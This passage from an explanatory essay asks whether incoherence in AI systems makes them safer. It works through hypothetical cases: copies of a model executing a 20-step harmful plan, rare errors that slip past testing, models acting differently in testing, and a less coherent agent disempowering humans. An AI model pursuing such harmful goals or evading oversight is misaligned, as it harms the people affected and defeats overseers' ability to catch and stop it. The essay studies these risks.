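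The example of companies suggests that b is often below 1. One of the LessWrong commenters thinks Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is obviously far more capable. The commenter distinguishes two kinds of coherence. *Relative coherence* is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, and *absolute coherence* is its ability to put many things together at all. Google may have lost some relative coherence while gaining a great deal of absolute coherence. Another commenter argues that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent one, and might never need to become more coherent.

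However, the rule wrongly treats uncoordinated effort as if it had no effect. Suppose 510,000 copies are trying to build a dam while 490,000 are trying to remove it. The net effort in favour of the dam is 20,000 copies, or 2% of the total, as in the muddled system above. But a million copies are buying concrete, hiring diggers and fighting over the river, and the people who live beside it would be much worse off than if only 20,000 copies were at work.

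### Whether incoherence would make AI safer

Many fears about advanced AI concern a system that persistently pursues a harmful goal. Incoherence could weaken that pursuit. In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein argues that if a model's errors come mostly from variance, any goal it wasn't trained to pursue is unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. He makes an exception for harmful goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend focusing relatively more on such goals.

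Suppose copies of an AI system are carrying out a harmful plan with 20 steps, and at each step the copy in charge has a 90% chance of continuing the plan instead of doing something else. The plan then succeeds only about 12% of the time. If people notice the first failed attempt and shut the system down, its incoherence has protected them. If nobody notices and the copies can try 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 90%.

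Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a consistent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. This seems too confident, since KataGo's blind spot went unseen through an enormous amount of ordinary play. Amodei also warns that problems may not show up in testing, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances.

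Accidents become harder to predict. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Small random errors also tend to build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and Hägele and colleagues note that real-world actions are often irreversible.

A mistake that a model makes every time is fairly easy to find, but one that it makes at random, once in 100,000 decisions, has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. If a million copies each made 1,000 decisions a day, they would make that mistake about 10,000 times a day. Interactions between agents add uncertainty. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, feared that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose combined behaviour nobody had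 foreseen or intended.

A system could also be incoherent in most respects and still coherent enough to do serious harm. A model that contradicts itself about pet parrots and hotel prices might be consistent when it breaks into computer networks. Amodei expects some fraction of models' strange behaviours to be focused and persistent, and some fraction to be destructive. He doesn't think disaster is inevitable, but he considers the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability plausible and extremely dangerous.

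Incoherence is also an unreliable safeguard because developers have good commercial reasons to remove it. Customers want systems that can work on a long task without losing track, and developers won't long tolerate a flaw that costs £10 million a day just because it might one day disrupt a harmful plan. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for a point at which intelligence and coherence start to rise together, and would treat it as a warning sign. Amodei says that models already become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable, although staying on one task for a day is very different from pursuing one goal across every task.
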